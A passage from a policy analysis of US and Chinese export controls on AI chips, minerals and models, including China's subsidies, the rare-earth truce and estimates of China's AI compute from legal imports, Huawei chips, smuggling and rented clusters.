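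Although some older chips go into weapons, they are poor candidates for export controls, mainly because China makes so many of them itself. The danger may instead be American dependence on Chinese chips. If Chinese suppliers drive others out of business, American carmakers could end up in the same position as the importers in the example. That would be a reason to subsidise factories at home or buy from allies, not to restrict exports.

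Export controls on chipmaking machines are harder to judge than controls on chips, because Chinese factories can use ASML's immersion lithography machines to make both older chips and more advanced ones. A ban like the one in the MATCH Act would therefore affect much ordinary production, and ASML, a Dutch company, would bear a large part of the cost.

Export controls on open-weight models fail on enforcement, because anyone can copy the weights once a developer publishes them, and on supply, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish models of their own. If Washington stopped American developers from publishing theirs, users in other countries could switch to the Chinese ones, which would weaken American influence in the way that *The Great Game* describes. A government that considers a particular model too dangerous to publish would have to stop its release through domestic safety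 rules for developers, because an export licence would come too late.

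## China's own industrial policy and export controls

China was subsidising its chip industry well before the broad US export controls of 2022, and it now has extensive controls of its own. Chinese officials describe both as a defence against an American attempt to hold the country back.

### Beijing's case

In March 2023 President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". When Washington issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it was "overstretching the concept of national security". He added that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy", according to *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025) in the state newspaper Global Times. The Commerce Ministry argued that the rule would hurt companies worldwide, including American ones, according to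 Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025).

China's official policy is self-reliance. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should build its own AI chips and basic software, and that AI could be an "international public good". That October the Communist Party's guidelines for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips.

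Beijing's complaint about containment has some merit. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in advanced chips, which went well beyond keeping them out of weapons. But China's push for self-reliance is more than a response to American pressure. The law firm HSF Kramer notes in its guide to Chinese AI rules that China's cabinet set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017. That was almost two years before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List.

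Beijing's approach to AI has changed over time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which leaders tighten political control over AI when they feel technologically confident and the economy is strong, and favour growth when they feel less confident and the economy is weak. DeepSeek's success restored their confidence while the economy was still weak, which made their next moves harder to predict.

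### How the state pays for chips

Made in China 2025, a plan from May 2015, covered ten industries. It called for domestic suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Officials stopped using the name after foreign governments complained, but kept most of the policies.

China's central government funds the chip industry mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The finance ministry, state banks and state companies put 138.7 billion yuan into its first round in 2014, 204 billion into the second in 2019 and 344 billion into the third in 2024. The total, about 687 billion yuan, is close to $100 billion, roughly twice what the CHIPS Act provides for chip manufacturing. The comparison is crude because the CHIPS Act mostly gives grants, while the Big Fund buys shares that it may later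 sell at a profit.

State shareholders can accept years of losses that would drive away private ones. The OECD found that governments gave 21 large chip companies more than $50 billion in support between 2014 and 2018. Equity investment on below-market terms was concentrated in China.

About two-thirds of the first round went to factories and only about 6 percent to machines and materials. That looks like a mistake in hindsight, since the factories depended on foreign machines that the United States could cut off. Later rounds gave more to machine makers.

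Local governments add a great deal of money, though nobody has a reliable total. The memory maker CXMT began as a project of the city of Hefei, whose investment company agreed to raise four-fifths of the first 18 billion yuan. In May 2020 the Big Fund and a Shanghai fund put $2.25 billion into SMIC's most advanced plant. The US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2023 that Huawei was getting about $30 billion in state support to build chip factories, but the association represents Huawei's competitors and the money is hard to trace. Chipmakers with sufficiently advanced factories can also go ten years without paying corporate income tax.

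### Finding customers

Chipmakers also need customers, so Beijing puts pressure on buyers, as it did when it limited H200 imports. In late 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 percent complete. Reuters also reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to show that at least half of their new equipment was Chinese. These orders help Huawei and Chinese toolmakers as subsidies would, but the burden falls on their customers, who get slower chips and less reliable machines.

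Cheap electricity offsets some of the cost of using Chinese chips. Since 2022 a national programme has steered data centres towards western provinces with plenty of power. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. At half price, a data centre using 50 percent more electricity would pay 75 percent as much as one running H20s at full price (1.5 × 0.5). The subsidy can make an inefficient chip cheaper to run, but it does not help a company that cannot get enough chips.

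The AI Plus programme, announced in August 2025, is meant to increase demand for AI. It directs ministries and local governments to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and administration. The target is for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear how adoption would be measured. Most of this use is inference, and Chinese chips are better suited to inference than to frontier training. AI Plus therefore also supports the chip policy, provided Chinese factories can make enough chips to meet the demand.

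### What the money bought

Some of China's spending on chipmaking produced nothing. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017 with plans for a $20 billion factory, hired a former TSMC executive and bought an ASML machine, but collapsed without making a commercial chip. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least six large projects that failed over three years, at a cost of at least $2.3 billion. Tsinghua Unigroup, once the government's favourite chip company, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. Investigators detained the Big Fund's head, Ding Wenwu, in 2022, and in 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

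These cases are spectacular but account for little of the money invested. A bigger worry is money that goes to companies that survive without improving much. In *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022), Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li compared listed Chinese companies. They found that companies targeted by the plan received more innovation subsidies, but found little evidence that their productivity, research spending, patents or profits rose as a result. A 2025 IMF working paper estimated that China's industrial policy costs about 4 percent of GDP a year and lowered productivity across the economy by 1.2 percent by misallocating capital and workers.

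China also missed its targets for chips. In 2021 factories in China supplied about 17 percent of the chips the country used, by one market researcher's count, and foreign-owned plants made more than half of those.

But China's chip industry has made real gains. CXMT, which made its first memory chips in 2019, is now the fourth-largest producer, behind three South Korean and US companies. SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 without EUV machines, and Chinese toolmakers have also made progress. Private investors probably would not have funded all this, given how long the companies lost money.

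The studies and the gains are compatible, because Beijing is paying for protection against an embargo, which productivity figures leave out. In Kooi's terms, a Chinese factory that can keep working through an embargo has a security value that its profits do not reflect. An expensive, second-rate chip industry may be a poor investment in peacetime but still be worth having once foreign suppliers stop delivering. This argument is weaker for Wuhan Hongxin, which would not have helped in an embargo.

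### Controls on minerals

The main chokepoints China controls are in minerals. It produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and much of its germanium, used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for both. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. AI processors are made mostly of silicon, so the ban put more pressure on American industry in general than on AI.

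Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, gave China more leverage. China mines about 60 percent of the world's supply and does about 90 percent of the processing. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licenses, decided case by case, for seven of the metals. They include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

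In October 2025 Beijing extended its export controls to five more metals (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), along with processing equipment and some battery materials. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow supplies for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, a threshold close to the one in the American rules on chip factories.

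The October measures deliberately resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology law, had described an earlier clause as China's version of that rule, though the clause was weaker because it only let the Commerce Ministry require licences for foreign-made goods in cases it chose. The October measures used that power, which is awkward for a government that had accused Washington of abusing export controls. Chinese officials can reply that they were defending themselves with a method Washington invented.

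IFP, a Washington think tank, thought Beijing probably wanted to gain bargaining power and retaliate, and perhaps also to strengthen Chinese manufacturers that use rare earths. It warned that concessions on American export controls would encourage China to escalate again. The US government made such a concession anyway when it suspended the Affiliates Rule.

### The truce

Trump and Xi settled the terms in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China paused the October measures for a year, lifted its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States for about as long, and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, held off on higher tariffs and suspended port fees on Chinese ships.

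The truce has held, but only through short extensions. After Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start discussing AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). On 9 November, China extended its pause on the October measures by two months as part of a wider suspension of tariffs and countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that Washington also formalised the extension.

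The suspension of the mineral ban had a separate deadline, which Beijing extended on 24 November to 27 January 2027, days after another Trump–Xi summit. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reports three meetings between the two presidents in 2026, with another planned at a G20 summit. BIS had filed its rule on rented chips only eight days before the extension, so Beijing evidently chose not to respond by restoring the mineral ban, at least for now.

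| Chinese measure | Began or announced | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | December 2024 | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Five more rare earths, and foreign goods made with Chinese ones | October 2025 | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
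| Controls on 23 AI technologies | October 2026 | Draft, but exporters must already register |

*China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) stresses that the pause never covered the licences for seven rare earths. Beijing can therefore still slow deliveries of the metals that magnet makers need most without formally breaking the truce.

### The draft list of October 2026

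China has restricted exports of some AI technology since August 2020. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, the government added personalised recommendation systems to its list of restricted exports three weeks after Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance. This gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export controls (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The prohibited group includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists in this group the core technology of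 large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve the military, central government functions or critical infrastructure. The technologies that would require licences include designs for stacked AI chips and AI tools for finding software flaws.

The exemptions are broad. Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, is outside the controls. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, set out the ministry's explanation of how the rules would treat other cases:

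- Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, because the technology itself stays in China.
- Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, but the licence would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as a Chinese company's own foreign cloud.
- Automatic licences would also cover new open-source releases, Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and chip designs sent to foreign factories.
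- Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing proposed in 2025, would get extra help with exports for training and technology sharing.

The rules for new open-source releases matter most to other countries, because open-weight models are China's most widely used AI export. A model that is already public stays free to use. A developer publishing a new model that contains restricted technology would have to apply for a licence first, even if approval were automatic. The ministry would know about each such release in advance and could presumably end automatic approval if its policy changed.

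Chinese companies had warned during consultations in the summer that tighter rules could slow innovation and make it harder to win users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The exemptions address much of that concern and let Beijing keep presenting itself as a supplier of open technology to poorer countries. But access would depend partly on official approval, and for some countries on joining an organisation that Beijing sponsors.

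The public comment period ended on 15 November, and the list is not yet final. Since the day of the announcement, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way. Registration also applies when a foreigner takes control of the company that owns the technology, so the draft already affects takeovers of Chinese AI start-ups. A month later Washington moved in the opposite direction and repealed its control on model weights.

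### What happened after the 2010 quotas

China had restricted rare earth exports once before, and that episode gives economists an unusual chance to study how a chokepoint works over several years. China had built its dominance in rare earths with export-tax refunds from 1985, limits on foreign ownership, low wages and lax environmental rules. Its share of world output rose from 27 percent in 1990 to over 90 percent by 2008. In July 2010 it cut the export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. In September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats, reports emerged that China had halted shipments to Japan. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold. China dropped the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

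Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured how manufacturers responded. For each industry, they calculated how much of five rare earths it needed, directly and through its suppliers, and how hard each metal was to replace. They then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010, using exports from the 50 largest economies and patents from 2002 to 2018. They used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them.

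Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gained 7.4 percent more of these patents after 2010, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. China's own exposed industries, which still had plentiful rare earths, showed no significant gain in either. The export effect was clear for Europe and Japan but statistically indistinguishable from zero for the United States. These results compare industries, so they do not show that the quotas made any country richer overall.

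The explanation depends on how easily a buyer can replace the restricted input. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour, and technology stays fixed, spending on rare earths relative to labour changes with their relative price *p* in proportion to

*p*^(1 − σ)

Alfaro and colleagues estimate σ at 0.77 for transport equipment. At that value, a tenfold rise in the price of rare earths increases relative spending on them by about 70 percent, because manufacturers cannot cut their use enough to offset the price. Inventions that save rare earths become more valuable, so companies look for them. In textiles, where σ is 1.39, the same price rise reduces relative spending by about 60 percent, so companies have less reason to look for such inventions.

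To estimate the effect on whole economies, the paper simulates a Chinese export tax on rare earths. If technology could not change, China's GDP would rise by about 0.15 percent, and GDP elsewhere would fall by between 0.041 and 0.076 percent. With innovation, China's GDP rises by 0.056 percent, and other countries lose no more than 0.029 percent. The tax still benefits China in the model, but innovation abroad cuts the gain by more than half.

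New mines and processing plants did much less to weaken China's position. The main American mine reopened but soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt, and China still dominates processing. Manufacturers learned to use less of the metals, but they did not find another supplier that was large enough. China therefore still had enough leverage in 2025 to win the suspension of the Affiliates Rule within weeks.

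The same reasoning applies to American controls on chips. If compute is hard to replace with engineers' time, a shortage makes compute-saving methods more valuable to Chinese developers, just as higher rare-earth prices made motors that use less of these metals more valuable. Building a rival supply of advanced chips is harder than saving compute, as building rival processing plants was harder than saving rare earths. China is spending far more on chips than other countries spent on rare earths after 2010. The comparison is limited because manufacturers regained access to rare earths after about five years, while most of the chip controls have no end date.

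Companies probably kept innovating after 2010 partly because they expected China to restrict exports again. A government can use a chokepoint to win a good deal quickly, as Beijing did in 2025, but to keep its advantage for decades it needs the believable restraint that Clayton and colleagues describe. Two-month extensions undermine that advantage because they give every magnet buyer a reason to look for another supplier even while the metals are still arriving.

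## How much computing power the controls have kept from China

Chinese companies buy foreign chips legally, make their own, smuggle in chips that the US government will not license, and rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that these four sources of compute provided a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
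|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The usual conversion divides a chip's 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Like total processing performance, this ignores memory, networking and software, so an H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e even though it may serve users better than an H100. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and networking, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold.

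A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated the total from the compute that China's models need for training and use, and its result was nearly the same. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

### Legal imports

The count of legal imports is the most reliable of the four, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Chinese buyers got about 1.5 million H20s (224,000 H100e), 116,000 H800s and smaller amounts of other chips. About 86 percent of this compute came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed to stay within US limits. Until April 2025, the controls did more to change which chips China could buy than to stop it from buying.

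Licensed H200 sales in 2026 probably added computing power equivalent to fewer than 100,000 H100s, which is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. If the 600,000 figure is right, the stored chips have more computing power than all the chips China had legally imported by the end of 2025.

### Chinese chips

Huawei supplied 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba was second. It sold 470,000 chips, but they were weak and added only 70,500 H100e.

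Not all of this production was domestic. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so Huawei's 1.25 million chips took about 1.9 million dies, and the dies from TSMC alone would have been enough. By SemiAnalysis's count, SMIC also made some dies, but McGuire thought SMIC might have made few or none. Much of the chips' memory was also foreign.

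Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei would thus make about one chip for every four of Nvidia's, but its share of the computing power would be much smaller because its chips are less powerful on average.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower type, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
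| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.77 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All Huawei | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 870,000 |
| All Nvidia | | 5,900,000 | 3.9 | 23,000,000 |

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and each has 6.7 times the performance, so Nvidia produces about 26 times as much compute. Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is slightly higher, at 880,000 H100e. That is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or 6 percent at the high end of the range. Huawei would have to make about 40 million of its chips to match Nvidia's output.

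The real gap is probably wider. On paper, a 910C has 77 percent of an H100's performance, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers got only 60 percent. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips, and plans systems of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and 15,488 for late 2027. Its largest sites are still small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

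Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about a million H100e a year by 2028 if it can use only Chinese HBM, or roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. This scenario leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which in 2026 provide three times as much compute as the chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei's published plans do not include more chips of that kind, but the company could change those plans, so 1 percent looks like a low estimate of what it could build without foreign parts.

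Earlier forecasts give reason to distrust any exact number. In December 2025, McGuire's generous case projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. The median case put Huawei's share at under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. McGuire described the generous case's 800,000 chips for 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier, and Epoch AI now uses 800,000.

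Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026, perhaps only 300,000. This was too pessimistic, because Huawei still had some foreign HBM left and gave half its chips a slower memory that they had thought unsuitable for leading models. But even if Huawei's chip count were wrong by a factor of five, Nvidia would still be far ahead.

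### Why memory is the tightest limit

A 910C carries 128 gigabytes of HBM, in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. Before the US control took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese firms had bought about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million of these chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Logic dies are easier for China to obtain than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with less than 10% of its advanced capacity. They estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have built over 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

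HBM is hard to make because a manufacturer has to stack thin memory dies and connect them vertically, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If a stack has eight layers and each comes out right 85 percent of the time, only 27 percent of stacks will work (0.85⁸). With a 96 percent success rate per layer, 72 percent will work.

Those results happen to be close to the real yields of CXMT and SK hynix. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), CXMT was preparing in late October to make HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, with a yield of 20 to 30 percent. SK hynix's yield is about 70 percent. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many stacks as SK hynix to end up with the same number it can sell. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation.

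CXMT is going ahead because its customers are desperate for HBM. It costs several times more through unofficial channels, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers have raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could start in 2027. As the stacking example shows, fairly small improvements in each layer could quickly raise CXMT's yield.

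More memory alone would not let Huawei catch up. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's advantage over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. In 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands, but the gap in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much compute. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more than compute for much inference, and reaches 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

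Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much high-bandwidth memory from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI also tried very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories in 2030. Under those assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

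### What the lack of EUV machines costs

The growing gap in compute per gigabyte comes largely from fabrication. SMIC has to use immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 nanometres for EUV machines. It therefore has to split the finest patterns over several exposures, and each extra exposure takes machine time and can add defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

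Huawei could make up for low density with larger dies, but these fail more often. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of dies of 800 square millimetres would work.

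The formula helps explain why Huawei's new Ascend 950 is less powerful than the older 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate from the example, the smaller dies raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably accepted a weaker chip to get more working ones, since it now depends on SMIC instead of TSMC.

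Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. In the long term, Huawei plans to narrow the gap by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the bonding machines this requires. But Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is likely to stack logic made with a far more advanced process.

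China has recently made more progress on lithography machines than many analysts expected. In July a state-backed company in Shanghai was reported to have begun producing immersion DUV machines, with the first due at SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong in 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts this with the AI Futures Project's forecast, made a month earlier, that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

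The forecast may still prove right about commercial scale. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the deployment as limited, and James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines would also only replace equipment that SMIC already has, so they would protect SMIC from a ban on ASML's DUV machines but would not give it a better process.

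Chinese EUV machines are much further off. In October, a Shanghai start-up unveiled a 15-watt light source, whereas the sources in ASML's machines produce 250 watts or more. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the start-up's source is three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of the machine. China also has a complete prototype EUV machine, but according to James it has not made any chips. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reaches a similar conclusion.

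### Smuggled chips

Smuggling may have brought China as much computing power as legal imports did. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That number combines two estimates. One begins with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e left legal channels or went missing. Epoch AI discounts this figure for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

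The weakest input is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100e really reached China, the total smuggled would be under 190,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, but both studies borrow from earlier work by CNAS, so it is not an independent check. Epoch AI arrives at a higher number mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A single piece of news can also change such estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

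Supermicro and Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the US Treasury and Commerce departments disagreed about, account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged compute. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, reportedly more than any other company in Southeast Asia. The imports included at least 136,000 processors, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100e.

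No court has found that those chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes a network of Megaspeed owners who may have ties to China. Since October 2023, companies with a Chinese parent have needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere, so if Megaspeed's parent is Chinese, many of its purchases may have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

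Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't rely on smugglers being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e.

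However, the records do not identify the chips, and two customs services can assign the same goods to different countries. Shipments into Malaysia are even harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers there in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that the computers could have been meant for smuggling or for Malaysia's own data centres, whose owners had reason to buy ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule.

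### Rented chips

Rented compute is the largest source in ChinaTalk's count, and only the estimate for smuggling is less certain. ChinaTalk listed the known clusters that serve Chinese companies, estimated a range for each, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The most important known cluster is the one ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, but none would say.

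The delay in sending data between China and the data centres seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using this compute for large training runs. ChinaTalk cites the delay as a reason to doubt that they can, but during training, chips mostly exchange data with others in the same cluster, and a few extra milliseconds between the cluster and an engineer in Beijing hardly matter. A reader of the ChinaTalk article made much the same point and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Chinese companies also rent newer chips than they can buy, so rented clusters may be among the best they have for training.

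### A twentieth or an eighth of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk found that they had access to about an eighth. The figures differ because Epoch AI counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and left out smuggled and rented ones. Adding ChinaTalk's other categories to Epoch AI's count, using a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents, accounts for the difference.

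| Compute included | H100e added | China's share so far |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1,163,000 | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 203,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 14.2% |

The final share is closer to a seventh. Two other sources support the subtotal of about 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9 percent. Epoch AI's study of customs records, published in October 2026, found that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China. A Chinese official has put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which equals 1.6 million H100e if the figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do. Lists of known Chinese data centres are less useful as a check because the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as only a lower bound.

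China's share of the world's AI computing power is probably falling. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Nvidia's output in 2026 alone should exceed the 20 million H100 equivalents that existed worldwide at the start of the year.

### What China would have bought

Estimating how much compute the controls have kept from China requires guessing what its companies would have bought in an open market. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. The same share of its 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e. That is probably too high, because American spending on data centres has grown fast since then. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much as their Chinese competitors, which puts China's share of their combined spending at one-eighth.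 The same share of Nvidia's output would be 2.9 million H100e. This may be too low, since Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips.

Huawei actually supplied about 0.9 million H100e in 2026, and licensed H200s added at most 0.1 million. Smugglers may have brought in another 0.3 to 0.5 million if they kept up their 2025 pace. Subtracting these supplies from what China would have bought from Nvidia leaves a loss of 1.4 to 4.5 million H100e in one year. On this rough estimate, China got between a fifth and a half of what it would have bought. The loss would be smaller if we counted chips from smaller Chinese designers and new rentals abroad, and larger if we counted any chips Huawei would have sold in an open market.

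The control on HBM may have had an effect of similar size. The 5 million 910Cs that Patel and colleagues thought possible would have provided 3.8 million H100e. That is an upper limit, because the chips would have needed 40 million stacks of HBM in a year when memory was scarce everywhere. The two losses also overlap, since companies with all the Nvidia chips they wanted would have ordered fewer from Huawei.

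Nvidia's order books could narrow the range, especially the Chinese orders it had to cancel after each new control. The budgets that Chinese cloud companies drew up before the controls could also narrow it. Neither source would show how much Beijing would have limited imports on its own, as it did with the H200.

### How much rented compute the new rule could remove

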